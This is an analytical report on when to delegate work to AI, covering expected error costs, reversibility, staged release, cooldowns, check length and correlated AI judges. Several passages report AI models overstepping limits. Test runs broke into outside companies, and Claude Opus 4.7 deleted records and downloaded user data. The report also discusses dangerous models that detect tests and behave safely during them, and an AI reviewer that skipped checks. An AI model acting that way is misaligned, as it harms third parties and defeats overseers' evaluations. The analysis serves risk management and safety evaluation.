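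Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, six, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. At that rate, a hundred runs would have a 0.4% chance of causing an incident. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times.

Those runs were not independent, because four of the six attacked the same company in the same test. When errors share a cause, a team is less likely to have any, but more likely to have many at once. In the extreme case, the team has a 99% chance of no missed errors and a 1% chance of 300, because a single fault would spoil all 300 tasks. The average is still three. If 300 simultaneous errors do more than 300 times the harm of one, as they might when they all expose the same network, multiplying L by the average number of errors understates the loss.

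### Three rules for an unknown L

Suppose the security engineer again needs access rules for model weights, with the same figures as before: ten hours to write them, one hour to check an AI draft, an error rate of 10% and a recall of 70%. This time, the engineer's handwritten rules contain a serious gap 2% of the time. The engineer believes a gap would cause between 50 and 1,000 hours of harm but cannot narrow the range. All these figures are invented.

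The table shows the expected cost of each option in hours at both ends of the range.

| Option | Cost if L is 50 | Cost if L is 1,000 | Chance of a gap in use | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 11.0 | 30.0 | 2.0% | 7.7 |
| Delegated and checked | 3.3 | 33.1 | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Delegated unchecked | 5.0 | 100.0 | 10.0% | 70.0 |

**Comparing L\* with the range.** Delegating with a check and working by hand have the same expected cost when L is about 728 hours. Delegation is better if the engineer's whole range for L is below 728, and writing the rules by hand is better if the whole range is above it. Here the range includes 728, so the choice depends on how likely the engineer thinks the higher values are. If L is either 50 or 1,000 hours, working by hand has the lower expected cost only if the chance of 1,000 is above 71%.

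The company could **cap the chance of a missed error** by allowing at most 2.5% of such rules to go into use with a serious gap. Handwritten rules meet this limit but checked AI drafts do not, so the engineer works by hand. The engineer would have to catch about 77% of the gaps to delegate under this cap, while a cap of 3.5% would allow both options. The engineer can apply a cap without estimating L, but whoever sets it needs some idea of the harm.

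One rule is to **minimise the largest regret**, where regret is the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the option that would have been best. If the engineer works by hand and L turns out to be 50, the regret is 7.7 hours, because checked delegation would have cost 3.3 hours instead of 11. If the engineer delegates with a check and L turns out to be 1,000, the regret is 3.1 hours, so checked delegation has the smallest worst-case regret. Intermediate values of L don't change this, because each option's regret is greatest at one end of the range.

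So the first rule gives no answer, the cap favours working by hand, and the regret rule favours delegation. Regret depends heavily on the top of the range, which is usually the least certain number. If the engineer raised the top from 1,000 hours to above about 1,400, the regret rule would also favour working by hand.

The engineer could also resolve the disagreement by having a colleague review the handwritten rules for an hour, as in case 3. The expected cost is then 11.5 hours if L is 50 and 17.4 hours if L is 1,000, with a 0.6% chance of a gap. This option meets the cap, and its largest regret, 8.2 hours, is now the smallest of the four. It also has the lowest expected cost if the engineer's average estimate of L is above about 376 hours.

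The new option also exposes a flaw in the regret rule. With review available, the largest regret rises to 12.6 hours for unreviewed work by hand and 15.7 for checked delegation, which reverses their order even though neither option has changed. Someone who uses this rule should therefore list all the realistic options first.

### Expected cost when losses are extreme

Expected cost works well for an organisation that does many tasks and can withstand the worst error on any of them. Over time, its total cost will be close to the sum of the expected costs, so no other rule is likely to do better. The rule also takes into account how likely each level of harm is. Suppose L averages 200 hours for the access rules. Checked delegation then has an expected cost of eight hours, compared with 14 for working by hand. An organisation that applied the 2.5% cap to 300 such tasks would spend about 1,800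 extra hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

This argument fails if harm has an infinite mean, because the average loss never converges, however many tasks the organisation does. Every option with any chance of a missed error, including working by hand, then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank the options. Chen and Wang illustrate this with the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game in which the prize doubles with each extra toss before the first tail. The average prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

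Chen and Wang accept that no real loss is infinite, but warn that capping the losses in a model can give varying or misleading results. Suppose that every missed error causes a loss of at least an hour and that the tail index is 0.7. The median loss is then 2.7 hours. The mean is 24 hours if losses are capped at 1,000 hours, and 208 if they are capped at a million. With the original L* of 89 hours, the researcher should delegate the table of reporting duties under the first cap and make it by hand under the second. The choice between these caps affects only the losses from the worst one in 126 errors, and the researcher has probably never seen an error that bad.

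An organisation may also fail before its losses average out. Cyentia found that the top 5% of losses exceeded the affected firm's annual revenue. A loss that the global insurance market can absorb could destroy a small research organisation. Henderson and colleagues are more optimistic about the insurance market, estimating that even an event a hundred times the largest of recent years would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, comparable to natural disasters that insurers have survived. They also expect people's reactions to limit the damage, as when companies switched off their computers during the NotPetya attack.

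Chen and Wang describe stochastic order, which can compare two risks even when the mean loss is infinite. It ranks one risk below another if the first is no more likely to exceed any given loss. In the engineer's example, reviewed handwritten rules are one-fifth as likely as checked AI drafts to contain a gap. If human and AI gaps do equal harm, the handwritten rules are one-fifth as likely to cause a loss above 100 hours, 10,000 hours or any other amount. The engineer can then ask whether that reduction is worth about nine extra hours of work, without estimating the mean. This is the strongest argument for a cap on work whose worst error the organisation could not survive.

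But caution can also lead to extreme losses. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realistic cybersecurity tests, because real attackers use the internet. A test without internet access is less likely to harm an outside company, but it may also fail to reveal what a model could do for an attacker after release. Skipping the test could be even worse. When both choices could lead to an extreme loss, a rule to avoid the worst case doesn't favour either, and people have to compare the probabilities, even if only roughly.

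After the break-ins, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with stricter controls. Tests now run in a sealed environment by default, and evaluators should verify that it is sealed before every test. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its declared scope.

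## Whether and when an error can be undone

A company with good backups could restore the records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted during the misconfigured test, but it couldn't be sure that every copy of the downloaded user data was gone. The harm from an error, L, therefore depends on whether people can still reverse its effects when they find it.

### The parts of L

Reversibility, q, is the probability that people can undo the effects of an error once they find it. Let U be the cost of undoing them, a the harm the error does each day, T the number of days until someone finds it, and I the loss if nobody can undo anything. Then

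L = q(U + aT) + (1 − q)I

Suppose an error in the researcher's table of reporting duties takes five hours to fix, does two hours of harm a day and is found after one day. Suppose also that an irreversible error causes a loss of 5,000 hours. These figures are invented. If the table is for an internal web page that the researcher can edit at any time, q might be 0.99, and L is about 57 hours. If the researcher sends the table to a legislature the day before a vote, q might be 0.05, and L is about 4,750 hours.

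Both versions of the table take ten hours to make and two to check, so V/P is 0.2 for each. But the break-even harm is 89 hours, and only the internal version falls below it, so the researcher should delegate that one and make the legislature's by hand. Delegating is worthwhile only if q, the chance of undoing an error, is above about 0.984. Even a q of 0.95 gives an L of 257 hours, almost three times the break-even harm.

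Even for the internal page, 50 of the 57 hours come from the 1% chance that the error is irreversible. Cutting the correction time from five hours to one would save only four hours per missed error, while raising q from 0.99 to 0.995 would save 25 hours. The researcher would do better to look for rare ways an internal error could get out, such as a colleague pasting the table into a public submission.

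The formula treats reversal as all or nothing, but people can often restore part of what they lost. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may later grow there and look much the same but have different ecological features. Similarly, a ministry can repeal a rule based on bad advice, but companies will already have spent money complying with it. U should include such losses.

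Withdrawing an action may also leave most of its effects in place. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the security company released a faulty update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The company withdrew it in about an hour, according to Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update*. By then the update had crashed more than 8.5 million systems, according to The Stack, and withdrawing it did not repair them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. In this case, T was very short but U was very large.

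### Finding errors after acceptance

Late discovery does more harm than the term aT alone measures, because q usually falls with time. Suppose the chance of undoing an error on the internal page shrinks by 1% a day as colleagues copy the entries into other documents, so that q is 0.99ᵀ. If someone finds the error after a day, L is 57 hours, as before. If they find it after thirty days, q is 0.74 and L is about 1,350 hours. If q had stayed at 0.99, L would have risen to only 114 hours.

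Discovery after acceptance acts as a second check. Readers, automated monitors and periodic audits all find errors that the checker missed. If they find a share s of missed errors, and an error that nobody finds costs the full I, the second check saves an average of

sq(I − U − aT)

per missed error. With an s of 0.8, that is about 3,950 hours for the internal page but only 200 for the legislature's version. In the second case, readers find just as many errors, but usually after the vote.

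The L of 57 hours holds only if someone always finds the error. If readers find only 80% of errors, sq replaces q, and L for the internal page rises to about 1,050 hours. This is probably too pessimistic, since an error that nobody notices may do little harm. But a team that calls its errors reversible should be able to name the person or system that would notice them. For a long-range forecast, feedback takes years, so no one may notice an error until it is too late to undo it.

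### What it costs to keep errors reversible

**Rollback**, or returning to an earlier version, reduces U. The team has to keep old versions, test that it can restore them, and make changes small enough to reverse separately. For a written document, the team also needs a list of everyone who received it, because correcting the file does nothing for a reader who has already acted on the old version.

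**Staged release** exposes a small group to a change before everyone else. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company releases software, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 1%. The example assumes that engineers take as long to detect and reverse the fault as they would after a full release. They have to compare the small group with the rest to detect it, because a 1% failure rate is easy to miss in the total.

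A staged release is another check, with its own recall. If harm is proportional to the number of people exposed, and a trial on 5% of users reveals 80% of faults (an invented figure), the expected harm per fault is 24% of what an immediate full release would cause. Most of that comes from the faults the trial misses. Google warns that a short trial may not be representative and that some performance faults appear only under heavy load. Engineers will also reject sound releases if the criteria for passing are too strict, and accept faulty ones if they are too loose. Staging doesn't help when one exposure is enough to cause the whole loss, as when a company gives its model weights to 5% of the public and so, in effect, to everyone.

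CrowdStrike had no such stage for this type of update. A bug in its automatic validator let the faulty file pass, and the company released it partly because of its "trust in the checks" the validator performed. It adopted staged releases afterwards.

Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, made a similar change after global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's configuration changes, including faulty ones, had previously spread worldwide within seconds. Cloudflare has since made gradual release, health monitoring and automatic rollback the default for configuration changes. Teams could already release these changes in stages, but doing so took each team a lot of work, and practice varied. The wider programme that included this change took "two and a bit quarters" of intensive engineering. That much work makes sense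 for a company that will use the system for many changes, but a small research group may be better off with a checklist.

**Expiry dates** limit T. Suppose that a gap in the access rules for model weights does two hours of harm a day and that nobody would notice it for 200 days. If the rules expire after 30 days and the engineer finds the gap when renewing them, the harm falls from 400 hours to 60. With a 3% chance of a missed gap, the expiry date prevents about ten hours of harm per set of rules on average, and six half-hour renewals take three hours of work. These figures are invented. The saving disappears if the engineer renews the rules without rereading them, and an expiry date doesn't help with weights that someone has already copied.

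**Waiting periods** give other people time to find an error before it does harm. Programmers use them against attackers who take over a popular software package and publish a malicious version, which automated tools then install in thousands of projects. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes William Woodruff's review of ten such attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to do damage, so a seven-day wait before installing new versions would have blocked most of the attacks.

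GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before acting on a new release. In September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The community caught them in about two hours, but automated tools can install a new version within minutes. Even a one-day wait might have spared the systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package.

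In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that it is effective. GitHub exempts security updates from the delay, which answers part of this objection. It also concedes that a three-day wait does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant for longer.

A waiting period works for software because researchers and automated scanners examine new versions in the meantime. A policy memo that sits in a folder for three days gets no such scrutiny, so the delay helps only if someone is assigned to read it.

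### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development with uncertain consequences. Someone who preserves the land now can still choose to develop it later, after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that choice open quasi-option value.

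Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The delegation rule has the same weakness if a team uses it only to choose between acting now and never acting.

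Suppose a safety team has a new method for making models reveal hidden abilities, and publishing it would be worth 30 hours of other researchers' work. There is a 10% chance that the method would mostly help attackers, doing harm equivalent to 200 hours of work. The team could instead ask outside experts to study the risk for a month. The delay would reduce the gain by eight hours, but the team would find out whether the method is harmful and could withhold it if so. The table shows the value of each choice in hours, using invented figures.

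| Choice | If the method is safe (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, harm is permanent | 30 | −170 | 10 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 22 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Publish now, harm can be undone for 20 | 30 | 10 | 28 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value and waiting is worth almost twice as much, so a team that considered only publishing now would choose the worse option. But if the team could undo the harm with 20 hours of work, perhaps by first sharing the method with a few partners who agree to delete it on request, acting now would be better. Waiting would then use up eight hours to avoid a small and unlikely loss.

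More generally, let g be the gain from acting, p the probability of harm, D the loss and c the cost of delay. If waiting always reveals the harm, it is better than acting now when

p(D − g) > (1 − p)c

In the example, the left side is 17 and the right side is 7.2. Waiting is still the better choice until the delay takes away about 19 of the 30 hours.

However, waiting may reveal only some of the problems. If the experts recognised a harmful method only half the time, waiting would be worth 10.9 hours, barely more than publishing now. If they recognised it less than about 45% of the time, the team should publish immediately. Recall therefore matters here too. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty.

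The same reasoning applies to business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm loses a year's sales. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

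Dixit and Pindyck later expanded this into a book, *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that their model and the earlier environmental one are formally equivalent. In both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

Pindyck also notes that a firm can't always wait, because a rival may enter the market first. Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD chapter discusses climate policy, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable but warming continues while governments wait for better evidence. A safety team that delays a warning about a dangerous model faces the same problem.

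The value of waiting is not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions about what the forests were worth. By analogy, a team with only a vague idea of I should probably improve that estimate before calculating the value of a delay.

Waiting often does little harm in AI work because drafting and acting are separate steps. A team can have an AI write an email to a regulator today and decide next week whether to send it. Sending the email is the irreversible step, and until then the team can delete the draft without consequence.

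### Reversibility in AI delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make reversibility part of a general framework for handing tasks to AI agents. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a task, including these three:

- verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking the result
- criticality, the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it fails
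- reversibility, the degree to which people can undo its effects

Verifiability combines V with part of what determines r. Criticality corresponds most closely to L, and reversibility to q and U. Listing the three separately allows for tasks that are easy to check but impossible to undo. Deleting a database, one of the paper's examples of an irreversible task, is quick to confirm. Other tasks are easy to undo but can be hard to check, such as flagging a database entry when it is unclear whether the entry deserved a flag.

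Under the framework, if a failed task is reversible, the system may automatically give it to another agent. If the task is irreversible and critical, the system should stop immediately or call in a person. Agents can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in areas such as healthcare they should get access only for the duration of a task, sometimes with a person's approval. The system should also automatically cancel the permissions of any agent that behaves suspiciously.

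Agents would also have to ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, when a check can still prevent the loss. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may start approving them without thinking. Limiting confirmation to irreversible actions helps only if such actions are rare.

For paid work between agents, the framework includes a dispute period. The agent posts a deposit, and the system treats the result as correct unless the client challenges it in time. For errors that surface long after a task is complete, Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the agent's reputation score. The risk of losing a deposit or reputation gives agents a reason to be careful, but these penalties don't reverse the harm.

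The framework is a design proposal that lists which characteristics should influence a decision. It doesn't give them numerical weights, so it cannot settle a case in which V/P favours delegation and reversibility counts against it. The formula for L can settle such a case if the team is willing to estimate each part of the formula.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' AI agents took through the company's API. Only 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

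Even if irreversible actions are rare, a long task can be likely to include one. If they were spread evenly at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that took a hundred actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower that chance for most tasks and raise it for some. Nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering, where version control makes most changes easy to reverse, so the 0.8% rate may be a poor guide to policy or security work.

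Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data. Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was, so the 73% is an upper limit. Some of the actions may have been simulated. The researchers saw each call in isolation, so they could not identify sequences of reversible steps that together did permanent harm. An agent can reverse a change to a file's access settings in a second, but it cannot undo a download that someone made in the meantime.

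People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, newer users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting the agent instead of approving its actions beforehand saves time when those actions are reversible, but it works poorly for an agent that can send emails, because the user may interrupt only after the email has gone.

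### The safe-feedback argument

For some alignment work, the test that would settle whether a result is right may itself be irreversible. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them if the drug is bad. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not apply to people.

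Developers who want to make AI more profitable have many tests available, from safe, indirect ones to direct ones that carry financial and legal risks. Even an irresponsible company could probably fail the direct tests several times and learn from it. For alignment, the most direct test is to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it does, nobody can adjust the system and try again. Safe alternatives, such as asking people whether a piece of alignment research looks good, may not measure what matters.

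Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Science has usually recovered from such mistakes because researchers kept testing and revising their theories. Belief in the aether did little damage over those decades, so a long T was acceptable. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. In the formula, q is then close to 0 and I is enormous.

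Smaller, safer tests can also provide information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where information arrives without the irreversible act, from dependent learning, where only the act reveals it. The case for acting on a small scale is stronger when learning is dependent. For example, an oil company can drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. How much it should drill depends on how quickly it learns. If one well reveals nearly everything, the company can stop there.

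The safe-feedback argument is too strong for current models because it claims, in effect, that no safe test can reveal much about alignment. Anthropic's simulated version of the misconfigured test was fairly direct, put no real company at risk and still showed large differences between models.

Such tests are less certain to work on more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. A more capable model might do neither. Developers could try to keep the gap between successive models small, so that each is only slightly riskier than the last, but an important ability might still appear suddenly.

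An invented example shows how good the tests would need to be. Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models, two dangerous ones and 81 safe ones pass, so 2.4% of those that pass are dangerous. If dangerous models can detect that they are being tested and behave safely during the test, it might flag only 20% of them. Then 9% of the models that pass are dangerous, only slightly less than the 10% with no test.

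Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on the loss. Releasing a model has a positive expected value when the chance of danger is below g/D, the gain divided by the loss. With the earlier gain of 30 and loss of 200, the limit is 15%, but a loss of 200,000 would reduce it to 0.015%. Five tests of the better kind would bring the risk below the lower limit if their errors were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

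So the reply works for losses that a developer or society could recover from. For the largest losses, developers would need informative tests and would also need to know how well those tests detect a model that is hiding something. Griffin regards the existence of "safe-ish, direct-ish" feedback as a core crux, and nobody has yet shown that such feedback exists for systems beyond human ability.

Researchers can collect some evidence about e and r without deploying anything dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the records of completed research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the real ones. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, to see which review methods help the non-expert. This is independent learning, which strengthens the case for waiting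 before an irreversible deployment, although waiting has a greater downside if competitors keep going.

Most alignment work also affects that final decision only indirectly. If an AI agent makes a mistake in an experiment on a small research model, the team can rerun the experiment next week, so q is high. But if a developer cites the result as a reason to release a powerful model, the same mistake is only as reversible as the release.

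## How much checking to buy, and who decides

The researcher with the table of reporting duties spends two hours checking it and catches 80% of the faulty versions. The researcher could instead skim the table in half an hour and catch fewer, or spend a day on it and catch more. How long to spend depends on the harm a missed error would do.

### The best length for a check

Suppose that each hour of checking finds the same share of whatever errors remain. After s hours, recall is

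r = 1 − exp(−ks)

where k measures how quickly the checker finds errors. If k is 1, the checker catches 63% of faulty outputs in one hour, 86% in two and 95% in three. If an hour costs c, then V = cs. With no human errors or false alarms, the expected cost of checked delegation is

G + cs + eP + e·exp(−ks)(L − P)

A longer check raises the second term and lowers the last. The total is lowest when one more minute of checking costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

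s = ln[ek(L − P)/c]/k

If ek(L − P)/c is below 1, no check is worthwhile.

Suppose e is 0.2, k and c are 1, and P is ten hours. The best check takes about 3.0 hours if a missed error does 110 hours of harm, and about 5.3 hours if it does 1,010 hours of harm. The task, the AI and the checker are the same in both cases, yet V/P is 0.30 in the first and 0.53 in the second. V/P has no definite value until someone decides how thorough the check should be, and that decision depends on L, which the ratio leaves out.

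This changes the earlier result that, with a two-hour check, the researcher should make the table by hand if a missed error does 200 hours of harm. A recall of 0.8 after two hours implies a k of about 0.8, so the best check at that level of harm takes about 4.75 hours. The total for checked delegation is then 9.2 hours, slightly less than the ten hours for making the table by hand. If the researcher can always lengthen the check, the break-even harm rises from 89 hours to about 360.

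Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the same formula and notes that, at the best effort, the probability of a missed error is c/[k(L − P)], which does not depend on e. In the illustration it is 1% when L is 110, whether the AI is wrong on 20% of tasks or 5%. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more reliable. Each tenfold fall in e removes 2.3 hours of checking, until e falls below 1% and the checker should stop checking.

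Using the formula requires an estimate of e, and underestimating e does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose L is 1,010 and the AI is wrong on 20% of tasks, but the checker believes it is wrong on 2%. The checker stops after 3.0 hours instead of 5.3, which saves 2.3 hours but adds nine hours of expected loss, for a net loss of 6.7 hours. If the checker instead believes the AI is wrong on 20% of tasks when it is wrong on 2%, they spend an extra 2.3 hours to prevent 0.9 hours of expected loss, for a net loss of 1.4 hours.

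Lijo tested these ideas on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The prompt counted each lookup in the filings as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Under the formula, the reviewer should check gradually more as drafts get worse. But in 96% of reviews, the model looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from one to the other between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. When 30% of drafts were wrong but Lijo told the model that only 3% were, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in nine. When given the true rate, it missed none. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified did little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

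Software engineers have used a formula of the same form since 1980 to decide how long to test a program before release. The expected number of faults replaces e, and the extra cost of fixing a fault after release replaces L − P. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it to a project's records of 397 faults, updating their estimates as the faults came in. Releasing the program when the formula first indicated it would have cost 21% more than releasing at the best time. Waiting for twenty more updates would have cut the excess to about 5%. This was one project with assumed prices, but it suggests that a team with a short record should check somewhat longer than the formula indicates.

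### When more of the same check stops helping

The formula assumes that enough time will reveal any error, but this is true of only some checks. Nine lookups covered every figure in Lijo's briefs, and the reviewer caught every planted error when it made all nine. With other checks, spending more time eventually stops helping. The researcher could repeatedly compare the table with the statutes it cites and never notice a law that the AI left out. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, running the same model three times found nothing that one run had missed.

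Let r_max be the highest recall that a kind of check can reach, so that

r = r_max[1 − exp(−ks)]

Even the longest check leaves an undetected error with probability e(1 − r_max), so the expected harm from missed errors is e(1 − r_max)L. This harm grows in proportion to L, while the best length for the check grows only with the logarithm of L. The table uses the earlier example, with e = 0.2 and P = 10 hours. It shows the value of L at which checked delegation and working by hand cost the same, if the checker chooses the best length.

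| Highest possible recall | Break-even harm (hours) | Length of check at that point (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,490 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 915 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 187 | 3.5 |

Even a ceiling of 99% lowers the break-even harm by a factor of six. With a ceiling of 90% and an L of 1,010, the errors that this kind of check can never find cause an average loss of 20 hours, twice the time it takes to do the task by hand. That check alone is therefore not enough to justify delegating the task.

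As in case 3, this can change if people also make errors, because at least 2.4% of accepted outputs are wrong and a person's error rate may be higher.

Few teams know the highest recall their reviewers can reach, however long they have. A seeding exercise can give a rough estimate if the organiser varies the time allowed. If recall is 60% after one hour, 75% after two and 76% after four, the reviewers have probably reached their limit.

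### Second checkers and repeated inspection

A team that has reached the ceiling of one check needs a different one. If two checkers miss errors independently, the share that both miss is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Two checkers that each have a recall of 0.8 would both miss 4% of faulty outputs if their misses were independent. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, that share rises by ρ√[r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂)], where r₁ and r₂ are the checkers' recalls. With a ρ of 0.5, they both miss 12%.

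Correlations of that size are realistic for AI. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. Using judges from different companies made almost no difference.

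Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which puts the limit at about 2.6 independent judges. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than 0.1%. Some of those items may be ambiguous, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree.

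A weaker checker that makes different mistakes can be more useful than another strong one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, though the small models were right just 66% of the time. If those accuracies were recall rates, two similar strong checkers, each with a recall of 0.9, would together miss about 6% of errors, while one of them paired with a small model would miss about 4.4%. But the small model would also reject about a third of sound outputs.

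Whether a second check makes delegation worthwhile depends on this overlap. In the illustration with a ceiling of 90% and L = 310 hours, delegating with one check of the best length has an expected total of 13.0 hours, so working by hand is better. Adding a one-hour second check that catches 80% of the errors the first missed lowers the total to 8.4 hours, which makes delegation better. If the second check catches only 40% of those errors because it shares the first one's blind spots, the total is 11.2 hours and working by hand is still better.

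These figures leave out false rejections, which grow with every round of checking. If two checkers each independently reject 10% of sound work, together they reject 19%. Another round is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes plus the effort of redoing the sound work it rejects.

Manufacturers have studied this trade-off for decades. In *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures*, Duffuaa and Khan (2005) modelled the inspection of critical components, such as aircraft parts, with three features that must each meet a specification. Inspectors classify each part as good, rework or scrap, and the factory can inspect accepted parts again. In the model, accepting a bad part costs 100,000 and scrapping a good one costs 10,000.

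Even at those prices, the best number of inspection rounds in the results was one or two. It was always one when inspectors scrapped good features at least 10% of the time, however often they missed bad ones. The table shows the cost per accepted part when other kinds of inspection error stay at 1%.

| Scrap features passed as good | Good features scrapped | Best number of rounds | Cost per accepted part |
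|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 4,561 |
| 15% | 1% | 2 | 5,802 |
| 1% | 15% | 1 | 13,054 |

Missing bad parts adds relatively little to the total cost, because another round of inspection catches most of them. Wrongly scrapping good parts adds much more, even though each mistake costs a tenth as much, because most features are good and another round would scrap more of them. The same problem could affect a team that sends every policy brief through four AI reviewers and rewrites whatever any of them rejects. However, Duffuaa and Khan assume prices and error rates rather than measuring them. A missed error in safety work can also do far more than ten times as much harm as a false rejection, which would justify more rounds.

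Where checks are placed matters, as well as how many there are. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* models a production line with several stages and finds that inspectors' average error rates can significantly change how many inspection stations to build and where to put them, while variation around those averages matters very little. For a long AI task, a team might do better to check the plan before the AI writes the report, because an error in the plan spoils everything after it.

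### Checking a random sample

A team that can't check every AI output may check a random tenth of them instead. This gives little protection, because with a recall of 0.8 the team catches only 8% of faulty outputs. If a check is worth doing on one output, it is worth doing on every similar one, which is why Deming's rule is to inspect all of them or none. Sampling is useful because the team learns about the outputs it doesn't check.

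Suppose the AI produces 300 summaries and the team checks thirty, again with a recall of 0.8. If 10% of the summaries are faulty, the team has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad one. If 1% are faulty, the chance is only 21%, so a clean sample is weak evidence against the three faulty summaries that are probably in the batch. But if a wrong instruction has spoiled half the batch, checking just five summaries gives a 92% chance of finding a bad one.

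A sample can also justify dropping the check, though Lijo shows that this takes a long record. If q is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile, a team needs about 3/q consecutive error-free audits to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below q. In the illustration, q is 1% when L is 110 hours, so the team needs about 300 error-free audits. When L is 1,010 hours, it needs about 3,000. The audits have to cover the same kind of task and the same AI. If the auditors catch only 80% of errors, the team needs a quarter more audits.

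When stakes are low, a model may be able to build a long enough record of clean audits to justify skipping review. In Lijo's main experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 made no natural errors in 140 briefs. At the prices in the prompt, 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping the review. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and Sonnet found nothing to correct.

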